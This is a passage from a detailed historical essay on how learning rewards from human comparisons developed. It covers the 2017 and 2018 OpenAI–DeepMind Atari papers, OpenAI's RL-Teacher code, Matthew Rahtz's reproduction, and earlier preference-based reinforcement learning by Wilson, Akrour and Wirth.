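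The new authors were Borja Ibarz, Tobias Pohlen and Geoffrey Irving. Irving joined OpenAI in mid-2017 and, as Christiano remembers it, was keen to start with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the later name for this family of methods) and then go beyond it. Pohlen had worked on learning from demonstrations at DeepMind. Hester and colleagues thank Pohlen, among many others, for help with DQfD, and Pohlen was the lead author of the May 2018 paper on its successor, *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018). The successor combined DQfD with a system in which 128 copies of the agent play at once. It outscored an average human player on 40 of 42 Atari games and was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to complete the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*.

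Bilal Piot and Olivier Pietquin link the two preference projects, though they wrote neither paper. Both co-wrote DQfD, which first appeared in April 2017, and both worked with Pohlen on its successor. Christiano and colleagues thank them for reading drafts of the 2017 preference paper, and Ibarz and colleagues thank them for feedback on the 2018 one. So at least two of the people who wrote DQfD knew about the preference method before it was public. The 2017 preference team also knew about DQfD, and cited it as part of a recent trend towards scaling such methods up to deep learning.

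Piot and Pietquin had also worked on learning rewards from people. In 2016 they published a method with Layla El Asri and two others that inferred a reward from scores, and both preference papers cite it. The demonstrations and preferences groups were therefore already connected before 2018.

### What the two companies planned

OpenAI and DeepMind presented the June 2017 paper as the start of a continuing collaboration. In DeepMind's announcement, Leike and colleagues described the experiments as the "first results from our collaboration", and a closing note listed all six authors as members of an "ongoing collaboration". OpenAI wrote a day later that the two organisations planned to continue working together on long-term AI safety.

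In both posts, the amount of human feedback was also presented as a problem, and the 2018 paper would take it up. DeepMind warned that a person might have to judge several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems. OpenAI said it would keep working to reduce the amount of feedback, and suggested that such techniques could "complement and extend" reinforcement learning and imitation learning. Seventeen months later, three of the same people published a method that began with imitation and typically halved the human time.

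Amodei went into more detail in an interview for The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017). His suggestions included semi-supervised learning, in which a model also learns from unlabelled examples, and feedback that carries more information, such as language or letting a person point to the part of the screen that shows good behaviour. Ibarz and colleagues tried semi-supervised training of the reward model, but list it among their unsuccessful ideas because it brought little improvement and made training less stable. Amodei did not mention demonstrations, but like the richer feedback he suggested, they convey more in each minute of a person's time. Neither of these suggestions was unusual in 2017, and the overlap would mean little if the two teams did not know each other.

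An interview with Jan Leike is also direct evidence that a sequel was under way (Wiblin and Harris 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*). The careers organisation 80,000 Hours published it on 16 March 2018. Leike told Wiblin that DeepMind and OpenAI had just started to collaborate on technical AI safety and were "currently doing more follow up work". The conversation probably took place in 2017, because Leike calls the June paper recent and places the excitement about AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in the previous year. AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016. If the interview does date from 2017, joint follow-up work began within about six months of the first paper. Leike did not name the project, but the 2018 Atari paper is the obvious candidate.

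Asked how the system might fail, Leike also described what happens when people stop giving feedback while the agent keeps learning, which is close to the situation later tested in 2018 with frozen reward models. Leike called the 2017 result a small step and expected it to prove very useful after further work by the team and by others who took it up. That expectation is the closest thing to a stated plan in the record, and it covers both continuation and reimplementation.

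Christiano recalls considering only synthetic labels for the first project, to show that an agent could learn from a practical amount of feedback. Amodei, then Christiano's manager, argued that going straight to human feedback would be more compelling. But the 2018 paper, with Amodei again as last author, relied mostly on synthetic labels. Christiano published this account in January 2023, more than five years after the events, so its dates are less reliable than those on the papers and posts.

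By November 2018 the DeepMind side was calling the whole line of work "reward modeling". In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed to learn a reward function from a user's feedback, train an agent on it, and eventually use agents trained this way to help people judge harder tasks. They cite the 2017 paper for learning from comparisons and the 2018 paper for combining kinds of feedback, alongside prototypes from other groups. Leike, Martic and Legg were among the six authors, and the acknowledgements thank Christiano, Irving, Amodei and Ibarz. Almost everyone who had worked on either preference paper was still in contact with the others.

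### Which parts carried over

Ibarz and colleagues call the 2017 paper the "direct predecessor of our work", with similar tasks, rewards, policy architectures and preference learning scheme. Their appendix shows how similar the two were. The table compares the 2018 set-up with the 2017 Atari experiments.

| Component | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model network | Four convolutional layers, a layer of 64 units, one output | Same |
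| Input to the reward model | Four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels | Same |
| Loss | Cross-entropy, with a 10% allowance for random answers | Same |
| Protection against memorising labels | Adaptive penalty on large weights | Same, with some additions |
| Clip length | 25 steps | Same |
| Labelling schedule | 500 labels first, then a falling rate | Same pattern, with a larger maximum |
| End of an episode | Hidden from the agent | Same |
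| Contractors' instructions | Judge only what happens in the clip | Same |
| Agent | Advantage actor-critic | DQN or DQfD |
| Number of reward models | Three, averaged | One |
| Choice of clips | Pairs on which the models disagree most | Random |
| Labels available for training | The latest 3,000 | All of them |
| Timing | Agent and reward model train simultaneously | They take turns |

Some of the shared details are quite arbitrary. A few thousand labels are few enough for a network to memorise, so both teams set aside a fraction 1/e of them, about 37%, and used these to test the reward model. If the loss on the held-out labels was more than 50% above the loss on the training labels, the program strengthened the penalty on large network weights. If the gap was under 10%, it relaxed the penalty. Both teams also reduced the rate of labelling roughly in proportion to

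$$\frac{5 \cdot 10^6}{T + 5 \cdot 10^6}$$

where T measures how long the agent has been training. The rate falls to half its starting value when T reaches 5 million, and to one-eleventh at 50 million, where the runs ended.

Two groups could have used the same formula to link rewards to choices because both took it from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952. A common source that old cannot plausibly explain why both held back 37% of the labels or used 5 million in the schedule, so these numbers must have come from the 2017 project. But a stranger could have copied most of them from the published paper. The numbers alone therefore fit a reimplementation equally well, and the author list is needed to show that the 2018 paper was a continuation.

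Some of the text carried over too. The appendices of both papers describe hiding the end of each game as "effectively converting the environment into a single continuous episode". The next sentence, about replacing the end of an episode with a penalty in every game except *Pong*, is also identical. Ibarz and colleagues do not say whether they reused the 2017 code. With two companies involved and a new agent to build, they may have rewritten much of it.

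Several of the changes also trace back to the first project. In their experiments on removing components, Christiano and colleagues had tested the method with a single reward model and with randomly chosen clips. The 2018 team made both standard. The 2018 reward model used only observations, just as the 2017 Atari model had used only the screen. The general 2017 formula also includes actions, and a conference reviewer asked why the 2018 model left them out. Ibarz and colleagues tried adding them and found no benefit.

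Ibarz and colleagues made modest changes to the reward model. They added random noise to the images, changed the setting for dropout (a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training), and penalised large predicted rewards. All three changes further protected against memorising the labels.

The other half of the method came from DQfD almost as directly. Ibarz and colleagues describe their work as based on it, and they used the recordings that Hester and colleagues had collected from their game tester. They retuned the algorithm, as one would expect when fitting a known algorithm to a new kind of reward. DQfD had pretrained on 750,000 batches of recorded play, while the 2018 agent used 80,000 over its two rounds. The margin by which the player's action had to lead rose from 0.8 to 1, and the longer of the two look-aheads used to estimate future reward shrank from ten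 steps to three.

### How the reviewers saw it

The machine learning conference NIPS accepted Ibarz and colleagues' paper for its December 2018 meeting and published three anonymous reviews. One reviewer described the scheme as "sequentially combining existing methods" of learning from demonstrations and from preferences. Another also called it a combination of existing methods, and praised the depth of the experiments and the quality of the scholarship. The remaining reviewer described an algorithm that builds on DQfD and then refines the policy with preferences. None of them treated learning a reward from comparisons as new.

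The reviewers' doubts were about other things. The reviewer who stressed DQfD stayed at a "weak accept" after reading the authors' reply, worried that synthetic labels were simply passing the game's own reward to the agent. The same reviewer asked whether people's time would be better used recording more demonstrations than comparing clips. The published paper did not test this, but half of the demonstrations worked about as well as all of them, which suggests that more would have added little.

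The submitted version had evidently claimed that Atari games were simple enough for many experiments, which a reviewer doubted "unless you're a large industrial research lab". The main comparison took 324 runs of 50 million steps each (nine games, three variants of the method that used labels, four label counts and three runs of each), not counting the runs with human labellers. Few university groups could have produced the same paper in 2018, even if they had thought of the same combination, so the absence of a rival paper from that year is poor evidence that nobody else had the idea.

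### How much independence remains

One can still argue that the 2018 paper was partly independent. It had a new first author, while the first author of the 2017 paper was busy with other work. The change of first author is the weakest part of this argument, since Leike, Legg and Amodei worked on both papers and Martic advised on the second.

The new agent is slightly stronger evidence of independence, because the team had to adapt Q-learning to a changing reward. But the 2017 design already allowed for a different agent, since Christiano and colleagues wrote that once the reward model supplies the rewards, any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task can learn from them. In their 2018 research plan, Leike and colleagues list the freedom to plug in a more capable agent among the advantages of learning the reward separately. Replacing the agent was a way of using the method and did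 not require rediscovering it.

The demonstrations are the main part of the case for independence, because that half of the 2018 method would almost certainly have existed without OpenAI and DeepMind's work on human preferences. DQfD was public two months before the preference paper. Hester and colleagues took its central ingredient, the margin loss, from a 2014 paper by Piot, Matthieu Geist and Pietquin, who had also named this kind of learning "reinforcement learning with expert demonstrations". In a 2016 workshop paper, Aravind Lakshminarayanan, Sherjil Ozair and Yoshua Bengio had trained a deep Q-network on imitation and reward together, although their demonstrations came from a trained agent and they used a different imitation loss. Hester and colleagues call that paper the work most closely related to their own.

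That independence covers the recordings, the pretraining and the margin loss, but not the reward model, so it is not evidence that anyone else would have arrived at comparison-based deep reward learning. DQfD and its successor both needed the real game score, which the 2017 method was designed to do without. Ibarz and colleagues write that their work differs from earlier combinations of imitation and deep reinforcement learning because it replaces the hand-coded reward with a learned one. The learned reward came from the 2017 project, and the people who combined it with demonstrations already knew both methods.

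In the comments below the 2023 post, Christiano argued that the broader method did not depend on its first authors, writing that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". The post contains some evidence that it would not have been done soon, since most machine learning researchers Christiano spoke to before 2017 thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. A commenter objected that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the only other capabilities-focused laboratory with its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which had many of the same employees. The commenter added that teams without such ties to Christiano or OpenAI would be more convincing evidence. That exchange was about language models, but the objection applies equally to Atari. The 2018 paper cannot support Christiano's claim, because the people who wrote it had not needed to find the method themselves.

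## OpenAI's released code and an outsider's reproduction

In 2017, people outside OpenAI and DeepMind who wanted to use the method could download the code OpenAI released that summer or build the system from the paper. Either way they already knew of the 2017 work, so neither approach could count as independent discovery. But shared code might explain why later results resembled the first one, whereas an outsider's rebuild tests whether the published description is enough to make the method work.

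### RL-Teacher

OpenAI released its code, called RL-Teacher, on 3 August 2017, about seven weeks after the paper. OpenAI's announcement, *Gathering human feedback* (2017), describes it as an open-source implementation of the company's interface for training AI with occasional human feedback. The release had three parts. The first was a reward model that users could plug into any agent. The second was a set of example agents that were ready to learn from the reward model, using algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), a simpler successor to the trust region method that trained the robots in the 2017 paper. The third was a web page that showed people pairs of clips and recorded their choices.

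OpenAI needed fewer than 1,000 lines of Python for all this, not counting the agents. The method added little code to an ordinary reinforcement learning system. Most of the complexity was in the agent, which other people had already written.

According to the *rl-teacher* documentation, these parts together implement the full system from the paper. In practice, the release covered only the simulated robots. The installation instructions begin with getting a MuJoCo licence, all the examples use MuJoCo, and Atari games required a separate extension.

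The documentation takes a new user through three stages. The user first trains an agent on the simulator's own reward, to check that the agent can learn at all. The second stage uses the reward model with 1,400 synthetic labels, which tests the reward learning without a person. In the third stage, a human provides the labels. In the example, the user teaches a robot arm called "Reacher" to spin counter-clockwise. The arm moves at random while the program collects 875 clips, and then the program pauses until the user has compared 175 pairs. The reward model trains on those answers, the arm starts learning, and the program shows the user a new pair to compare every few seconds.

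Other examples include a walking figure that learned ballet and a "Cheetah" that learned to tap-dance. The documentation describes all the videos as cherry-picked, so they don't show how often the system performed this well.

The release continued the 2017 project. According to the code's documentation, Christiano and Amodei designed the system and encouraged an open version. Max Harms, who was not an author of the paper, wrote substantial parts of the code and trained the ballet dancer. Catherine Olsson improved the documentation.

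### Who built on it

OpenAI asked users to report any experimental results. The documentation lists only one extension, for Atari, and Harms wrote that too. The extension changed how the program chooses comparisons by keeping the clips in a red-black tree, a data structure that stays sorted as new items arrive. A person compares each new clip with one near the middle of the order, then with one near the middle of the remaining half, and so on. Placing a clip among 1,000 others takes about ten comparisons.

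No published result from 2017 or 2018 appears to have depended on RL-Teacher. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) contains the earliest result that clearly did. Cao, Wong and Lin worked at two Australian universities and submitted the paper in July 2020, three years after the code came out. Their appendix links to kaichiuwong's repository *RLHPS*, which is described as an implementation of the 2017 method, with no mention of RL-Teacher. But the description repeats whole sentences from RL-Teacher's documentation, including the suggestion to teach the walker to do ballet.

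Cao and colleagues let the labeller say how strongly one clip was better, on a scale from 0 to 1, and tested this on five MuJoCo tasks with up to 1,400 labels. Their method section describes a program that computes the labels from the true reward, although the results refer to human inputs. The strength of each preference depends only on the winning clip's reward, so a narrow win between two excellent clips counts as a strong preference. The scaled labels beat ordinary ones in every task except Hopper, where all the methods ended up level. Ordinary labels also did well, and in Swimmer they led to a score of about 300, compared with 150 for PPO trained on the true reward. That agrees with the 2017 finding that an agent can learn better from a learned reward than from the true one.

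However, this kind of agreement is weaker evidence than a reimplementation from scratch would provide. If OpenAI's code contained a mistake that helped the agent, everyone who reused the code would inherit it. The repository also shows how easy such reuse is to miss, so RL-Teacher may have had users in 2017 and 2018 who never credited it.

### Whether shared code explains the 2018 paper

Ibarz and colleagues probably did not build on RL-Teacher, although their November 2018 paper on demonstrations and preferences resembles its predecessor closely enough to suggest shared code. They worked only on Atari, which RL-Teacher did not support. Their agents learned by estimating the value of actions, while RL-Teacher's PPO and trust region agents adjust the policy directly. They could in theory have taken just the reward model, since OpenAI had built it to work with any agent. But they would have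 had to replace its network, because Atari games supply images, not the short list of numbers, such as joint positions, that a simulated robot supplies.

The labelling schedules also differ. When RL-Teacher uses synthetic labels, the labelling rate halves at equal intervals as the number of labels approaches a chosen total. Ibarz and colleagues used the 2017 paper's formula, under which each halving takes twice as long as the one before, so here they followed the paper (or its private code) rather than the public release.

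Ibarz and colleagues also don't mention RL-Teacher in their main text, references or acknowledgements. Their team included three of the 2017 authors, so they had little need for it. If they reused any code, it was most likely the code for the original Atari experiments, which OpenAI's release did not include.

### A rebuild from the paper

Matthew Rahtz did the best-documented early reproduction alone, as a side project. Rahtz had seen people recommend reproducing papers as a way to get better at machine learning, and chose the 2017 paper as one of the most interesting of the previous year. Rahtz's account, *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), is mostly about how difficult the project turned out to be.

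The reproduction reached three milestones. In a small test world that Rahtz designed, an agent learned from synthetic labels to move a dot to the middle of a square. A second agent learned *Pong*, also from synthetic labels. The third learned from a person's choices to keep level with other cars in *Enduro*, one of the new behaviours Christiano and colleagues taught in 2017.

The *Enduro* result is the most impressive, because the game has no score for driving alongside other cars and the agent learned only from human judgement. It took about two and a half hours on one machine with a graphics processor. Comparing 500 pairs of clips of random driving took an hour, training the reward model on them took half an hour, and the agent trained for the last hour while the person kept comparing clips. Rahtz made the task slightly easier by ending each game before the weather changed, because the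 2017 paper reported that background changes confused the agent.

The reproduction is a narrow check on the 2017 paper. It covers one game with a score, one behaviour without a score, and no robots. *Pong* was also among the easiest of the original seven games, and Rahtz did not try *Breakout* or *Q\*bert*, on which the original method had struggled. The reproduction therefore confirms that the method works but cannot confirm the original paper's scores.

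### Eight months instead of three

Rahtz's pessimistic estimate for the project was three months, but it took about eight, partly because of other commitments. Rahtz spent most of the working time debugging, and getting the system to work in even a supposedly simple test world took four times as long as writing the first version.

The worst problem delayed Rahtz by a couple of months. A neural network usually learns better if its inputs are normalised, meaning shifted and scaled into a standard range. The agent and the reward model both received images from the game, but Rahtz had forgotten to normalise them for the reward model, and had not normalised the predicted rewards correctly either. The reward model still predicted the labeller's choices with good accuracy while the agent failed to learn, so checking that accuracy did not reveal the mistakes.

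The clue came from an unrelated experiment in which Rahtz gave the networks the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves. Training went much better. Rahtz asked why, and realised that subtracting one frame from the next turns an unchanging background into zeros, which partly makes up for missing normalisation.

Rahtz also left a puzzle about dropout unsolved. The program compares two clips by running each through its own copy of the reward network, and Rahtz discovered late on that dropout was switching off different parts of the two copies. This looked like an error, since the copies were supposed to treat both clips identically. But after Rahtz corrected it, the agent stopped learning, even though the reward model was as accurate as before.

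In both cases, the reward model's accuracy was a poor predictor of whether an agent could learn from it. Accuracy measures how well the model orders pairs of clips. An agent's learning also depends on the size and timing of the rewards, and the model can get either wrong while still ordering the clips correctly.

The results also depended on chance. Near the end of the project, Rahtz went back to the moving dot to set up a final test and could not get it to train. Of three new runs with the settings that had originally worked, only one succeeded. Each run starts from different random numbers, and the first had been lucky. The 2017 results with human labels also came from single runs, so this instability is a reason to be careful with them too.

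Repeating every run makes experiments expensive. A *Pong* run took about ten hours on 16 processor cores, so three runs took 480 core-hours and cost around $15 in rented computing. Over the whole project, Rahtz spent about $850 on 442 GPU hours and 7,700 CPU core-hours, and a university cluster provided more computing for free.

Other papers in the field posed similar difficulties. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017), in *Implementing the Deep Q-Network*, rebuilt DeepMind's original Atari agent, one of the best-known systems in the field. They point out that papers on complex systems cannot always describe every important setting and engineering solution. Readers usually have to rediscover the missing details through failed attempts of their own.

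### What the method could do without

Rahtz reached the three milestones without several parts of the 2017 design:

- **The group of reward models.** Rahtz trained a single model and chose clips at random, because early tests had suggested that random choice worked more often.
- **Adaptive regularisation.** Rahtz left out the adjustable penalty on large network weights and used only dropout.
- **The declining label rate.** The program asked for comparisons at a constant rate throughout.
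- **The allowance for mistakes.** Rahtz could not see how to add the assumed 10% chance of a random answer in a way that would affect the training.

The allowance does affect training, but mostly when an answer is very surprising. Let x be the summed reward of the chosen clip minus that of the other clip, and let p be the probability that the reward model gave to that choice before the allowance. Without the allowance, an answer pushes x upwards with a strength of 1 − p. With it, the strength becomes

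$$\frac{0.9\,p\,(1-p)}{0.9\,p + 0.05}$$

The allowance barely changes the push if the model gave the choice a probability of 73%, lowering it from 0.27 to 0.25, but lowers it from 0.98 to 0.26 if the model gave the choice only 2%. Synthetic labels contain no mistakes to guard against, which probably explains why Rahtz's *Pong* agent worked without the allowance.

Ibarz and colleagues also used a single reward model and randomly selected clips. They do not cite Rahtz. The 2017 paper had already tested both simplifications, so Rahtz and Ibarz's team could each have taken them from there.

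The omissions show that the central idea, fitting a reward to comparisons and training an agent on it, accounts for most of the success in easy tasks. The missing parts may still matter in harder games. Errors do little harm in *Pong* and a shortened *Enduro*, but in *Montezuma's Revenge* a few wrong labels were enough to hurt the 2018 agents' performance.

### How much Rahtz took from OpenAI

Rahtz adapted the agent from the advantage actor-critic program in Baselines, OpenAI's public collection of standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Christiano and colleagues had used the same kind of agent on Atari. Rahtz later advised others to reuse an existing implementation too, because anyone who also writes the learning algorithm can never be sure which part of the system is causing a failure. The Baselines code contained nothing about preferences, so Rahtz still wrote from scratch the part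 of the method that was new in 2017.

There is no sign that Rahtz used RL-Teacher. The blog post links to OpenAI's announcement of the research and to the paper, and recommends code by John Schulman of OpenAI for calculating running averages, but it never mentions RL-Teacher. The designs also differ, since Rahtz's system was built for images and its labeller typed answers at a command line instead of using a web page. Rahtz had trouble for eight months, which also suggests that he was not checking the work against a finished version, although RL-Teacher would have been of limited help with an image-handling bug. Rahtz may still have looked at RL-Teacher without mentioning it in the post.

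Whether Rahtz used OpenAI's released code would matter for ruling out an error copied from it. It makes no difference to the history of the idea, because Rahtz worked from the paper and described the project as a reproduction from the start.

### Building a method and thinking of it

Rahtz built a new version without the original code, which makes the project a good example of independent implementation but not of independent invention.

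Rahtz's independent implementation eventually worked on the tasks it was tested on. This is useful evidence about the original result, because a stranger's version would probably have failed if the 2017 agents had worked only because of a hidden bug, a leaked score or an unreported trick. Copying the method took one capable person eight months of spare time and less than $1,000.

Rahtz built the system on a private budget, which suggests that the cost of computing had not kept others from finding the idea. Merton thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable only once the necessary tools exist, and Rahtz's project suggests that they existed by 2018. But the low price does not show that the idea was bound to turn up soon. Rahtz took up the problem because of the paper, so the project is no evidence that anyone else was working on it.

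Rahtz also had the advantage of knowing that the method had worked for somebody else. For months, his reward model seemed accurate but his agent learned nothing. He kept looking for a bug, whereas a person who had thought of the method alone would have had good reason to give up, because they couldn't have told whether the idea was bad or the code had a hidden bug.

Rahtz drew a similar distinction after finishing. The project had greatly improved Rahtz's engineering but not, as far as Rahtz could tell, the research ability it was meant to build. The much harder part of research seemed to Rahtz to be finding ideas that are both interesting and workable, and a reproduction skips that part.

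### Later builds

Rahtz went on to do new research with the method. Rahtz, Fang and colleagues (2019) worked partly at the University of California, Berkeley, on *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design*, which introduced a tool for teaching an agent in stages. In *Lunar Lander*, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, the user first trained simple skills such as levelling out or drifting left, then demonstrated a landing by choosing among these skills, a few moments at a time. Each choice also counted as a preference for one short sequence over the alternatives, and a reward model in the style of the 2017 paper learned from these comparisons.

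With eight demonstrated landings, which took about 15 minutes, Rahtz and colleagues trained agents that landed successfully more than 90% of the time in all three runs. With the same 15 minutes of human time, the plain 2017 method succeeded in one run out of three. In the other two, the agent only learned to hover, because it never came close enough to landing to give the user a useful choice. The comparison favors the demonstrations somewhat, because it leaves out the roughly one hour spent training the simple skills beforehand. Still, the 2018 demonstrations were meant to prevent this same failure, and here it appeared in a different game with a different agent.

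In spring 2020 Cody Wild reorganised Rahtz's original reproduction for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. According to the Berkeley version's documentation, Rahtz's program had fixed options and supported only its three test environments. Wild turned it into a wrapper, a layer of software that sits between a game and an agent and replaces the game's reward with the predicted one. Researchers could then use it with any game that supplies images and any compatible agent, or start from an agent that had already learned by imitation. The new version kept Rahtz's simplifications, and Rahtz had written most of its files.

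Other researchers rebuilt the method as a baseline for their own work. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, includes a new implementation of the 2017 method, called PrefPPO, with PPO as the agent. By then, rebuilding the method was an ordinary part of making comparisons rather than a project in itself.

Current libraries supply most of what Rahtz had to write. *Learning a Reward Function using Preference Comparisons on Atari*, a tutorial for the open-source Python library imitation, builds the system for the game *Asteroids* from ready-made parts, including a reward network for images and a component that normalises inputs, the step that took Rahtz a couple of months. The tutorial also restarts the game whenever it ends and cuts every episode to the same length, a precaution similar to the one Christiano and colleagues took. Its settings are for demonstration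 only, and according to its comments, real training should allow much longer episodes.

Reward models for language models take even less work. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) has an exercise in which students start training one on the Bradley–Terry formula with a single command. They then change the model, the number of samples and the learning rate to see when the training signal becomes noisy or unstable.

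## Earlier preference-based reinforcement learning, and how small the 2017 step was

Rahtz started from the 2017 paper, but other researchers had been training agents from comparisons for years before it. Christiano and colleagues listed ten earlier papers on learning from human ratings or rankings and explained in some detail how their method related to three of them. If the 2017 result was only a small step beyond that earlier work, one of the earlier groups might soon have taken it.

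### Short clips and a hidden target policy

*A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) proposed showing an expert pairs of short runs that begin in the same state and asking which looks more like the desired behaviour. A 2011 method by Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag had required experts to judge long runs, and Wilson and colleagues thought short ones would be easier to assess.

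Their program does not learn a reward. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind, described by a list of numbers θ, and searches for the θ that best explains the expert's answers. The probability that the expert prefers clip ξ¹ to clip ξ² is

$$P(\xi^1 \succ \xi^2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\left(\frac{d(\xi^2,\theta) - d(\xi^1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here d is the expected distance between a clip and what the target policy would have done from the same starting state, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and σ sets how error-prone the expert is. If σ is 1 and the clips lie 1 and 2 units from the target, the expert picks the closer one about 84% of the time.

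Wilson and colleagues also tried two rules for choosing which pairs of clips to show. The first draws two plausible policies and shows a clip of each if the policies behave differently enough. The second picks the pair whose answer should most change the program's estimate of the target policy. In "mountain car", where a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, it took more than 500 randomly chosen comparisons to match the result of 50 chosen by the second rule. In another task, a two-link robot learned to swing into a handstand from only 25 randomly chosen comparisons. All four tasks were small, with policies of between 12 and 100 adjustable numbers, and all the answers came from a program that had access to the target policy.

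Christiano and colleagues wrote that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" this paper. They kept the short clips but replaced the target policy with a reward. They also gave up the shared starting state. The older method needs a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and most randomly chosen states of a complex task could never occur in practice. Their clips begin wherever the agent happened to be, which makes the answers harder to interpret, since one clip may look better only because it began in a better position.

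### A linear reward from whole runs

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, had swarm robotics in mind, where the goal concerns the whole swarm and nobody can write a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do. The robot performs a complete run, the expert says whether it beats the best run so far, and the program updates its estimate of what the expert likes. It scores a run u as

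$$U(u) = \sum_k w_k u_k$$

where u_k is the fraction of time the run spends in the k-th type of situation and w_k is a learned weight. This score is linear, meaning that each type of situation adds to it separately. To choose the next run, the program looks for one with a high value of

$$\mathbb{E}_w[\max(U(u_{\text{new}}),\, U(u_{\text{best}}))]$$

averaged over the weights that fit the answers so far. A risky run can do well by this measure, because if the expert dislikes it the program still has the old best run.

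The agents' policies were already neural networks, though tiny ones, with a single hidden layer of 9 or 99 units. Akrour and colleagues kept the score much simpler so that they could learn it from a moderate number of rankings and not overburden the expert. In tests on mountain car and a simulated cancer treatment, where a program again supplied the answers, the agent needed about 15 comparisons to match one that had learned from an expert's demonstration.

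Two years later Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a model of the user's mistakes, which assumes that the user can err when two runs are close in value. Teaching a cart to balance a pole took two comparisons, and teaching a program to ride a bicycle took about 15. Nao, a small humanoid robot, learned to reach a target pose, such as a raised hand, in about 10 comparisons, or 24 in a harder version. When the program underestimated a simulated user's competence, the user made more mistakes, because the program learned more slowly and kept showing pairs that were hard to tell apart.

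Christiano and colleagues said that they followed "the same basic approach" as these two papers, and that the main differences came from scale. The older work relied on a reward that was linear in hand-coded features, while their method had to work on Atari games without any. This description is slightly unfair to the 2012 paper, whose program found its types of situation automatically by clustering the robot's sensor and motor readings. Comparing clips instead of whole runs also let the 2017 team collect about a hundred times as many comparisons with less than ten times as much human time.

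Even this change had some precedent in earlier work. In 2012, Akrour and colleagues suggested that an expert might like or dislike a run because of some fragment of it, and that a program could learn preferences about fragments. They repeated the suggestion in 2014 and credited Wilson's paper as an inspiration.

### The closest predecessor

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, came closest to the 2017 procedure. Their program repeatedly estimates a reward from the comparisons so far, improves the policy, collects new runs and requests a new comparison. Like the deep agents of 2017, it is model-free, meaning it needs no given or learned model of how actions change the world.

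The mathematics is also close. The 2017 formula for the probability that a person prefers the first clip can be rewritten as

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\left(\sum_t \hat{r}^1_t - \sum_t \hat{r}^2_t\right)\right)}$$

where r̂¹ and r̂² are the predicted rewards in the two clips. Wirth and colleagues used the same S-shaped function of the difference between two runs' total rewards, with an adjustable steepness, later rewards counting for slightly less, and a reward that was linear in features of the state. In their version, though, the function had only a minor role. With n comparisons it received a weight of 1/n, and the rest went to a term that only checks whether the reward ranks the pair correctly. They also tried a simpler method based on linear programming, which did about as well and took under a tenth of a second, compared with 80 to 150 seconds for the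 more elaborate version.

Their policies were mostly Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts a good action by comparing the current state with stored examples. They tested their approach on a grid world, bicycle balancing and two swinging tasks, using at most about 40 simulated comparisons per run. They concluded that elaborate exploration may be unnecessary if the policy changes gradually enough. The 2017 team's tests with randomly chosen pairs also suggested this.

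The table sets the three older lines next to the 2017 paper.

| | Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Akrour and colleagues, 2012 and 2014 | Wirth and colleagues, 2016 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge compares | Short clips from the same start | A whole run and the best one so far | Whole runs from the same start | Short clips from different starts |
| What the program learns | A target policy | A linear score | A linear reward | A deep reward model |
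| Hardest tasks | Bicycle balancing | Bicycle balancing, Nao robot | Bicycle balancing, pendulum swing-up | Atari games, MuJoCo robots |
| Typical comparisons per task | Tens to hundreds | 2 to 30 | 15 to 40 | 700 for robots, 5,500 for Atari |
| Who answers | A program | Mostly a program | A program | People and programs |

Christiano and colleagues added one simple pole-balancing problem to their 2017 robot tasks because it was typical of what earlier papers had attempted. They discussed Wilson's and Akrour's work at length but mentioned the 2016 paper by Wirth and colleagues only in their list of ten.

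### Three reviewers disagree

NIPS accepted the paper by Christiano and colleagues for its December 2017 meeting and published three anonymous reviews, which disagree about how much of it was new. One reviewer noticed how close it was to the earlier paper.

The first reviewer recommended acceptance and expected the paper to "get a lot of attention from the community". The reviewer called the problem important, the approach interesting and the experiments well conducted, but had reservations about the lack of theory and about how closely the learned reward matched the true one.

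The second reviewer wrote only a few sentences. They described the work as existing systems applied to problems with many more dimensions, and the method as a trivial extension "without any major difficulties".

The third reviewer found the paper clear and technically sound but hesitated to accept it because the method was "not sufficiently different" from earlier work such as Wirth's. The reviewer was less enthusiastic if the main algorithmic contribution was using a neural network and moving to MuJoCo and Atari. It also troubled the reviewer that agents trained on synthetic labels sometimes beat agents trained on the true reward, and they did not accept the paper's explanation that the learned reward was smoother.

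The disagreement was about whether scaling counts as a contribution. Christiano and colleagues did not really dispute the point about novelty. They presented their work as scaling up preference-based reinforcement learning, and claimed the first evidence that it could work economically with the best agents of the time.

### What scaling required

The second reviewer was right that the equations had hardly changed. Replacing the weighted sum in Wirth's reward with a neural network takes one line. But a network has far more parameters than a linear reward, so it needs far more comparisons. A deep agent also needs thousands of hours of play, so some earlier methods, which let the agent learn only while a person was giving feedback, would have been hopeless on Atari.

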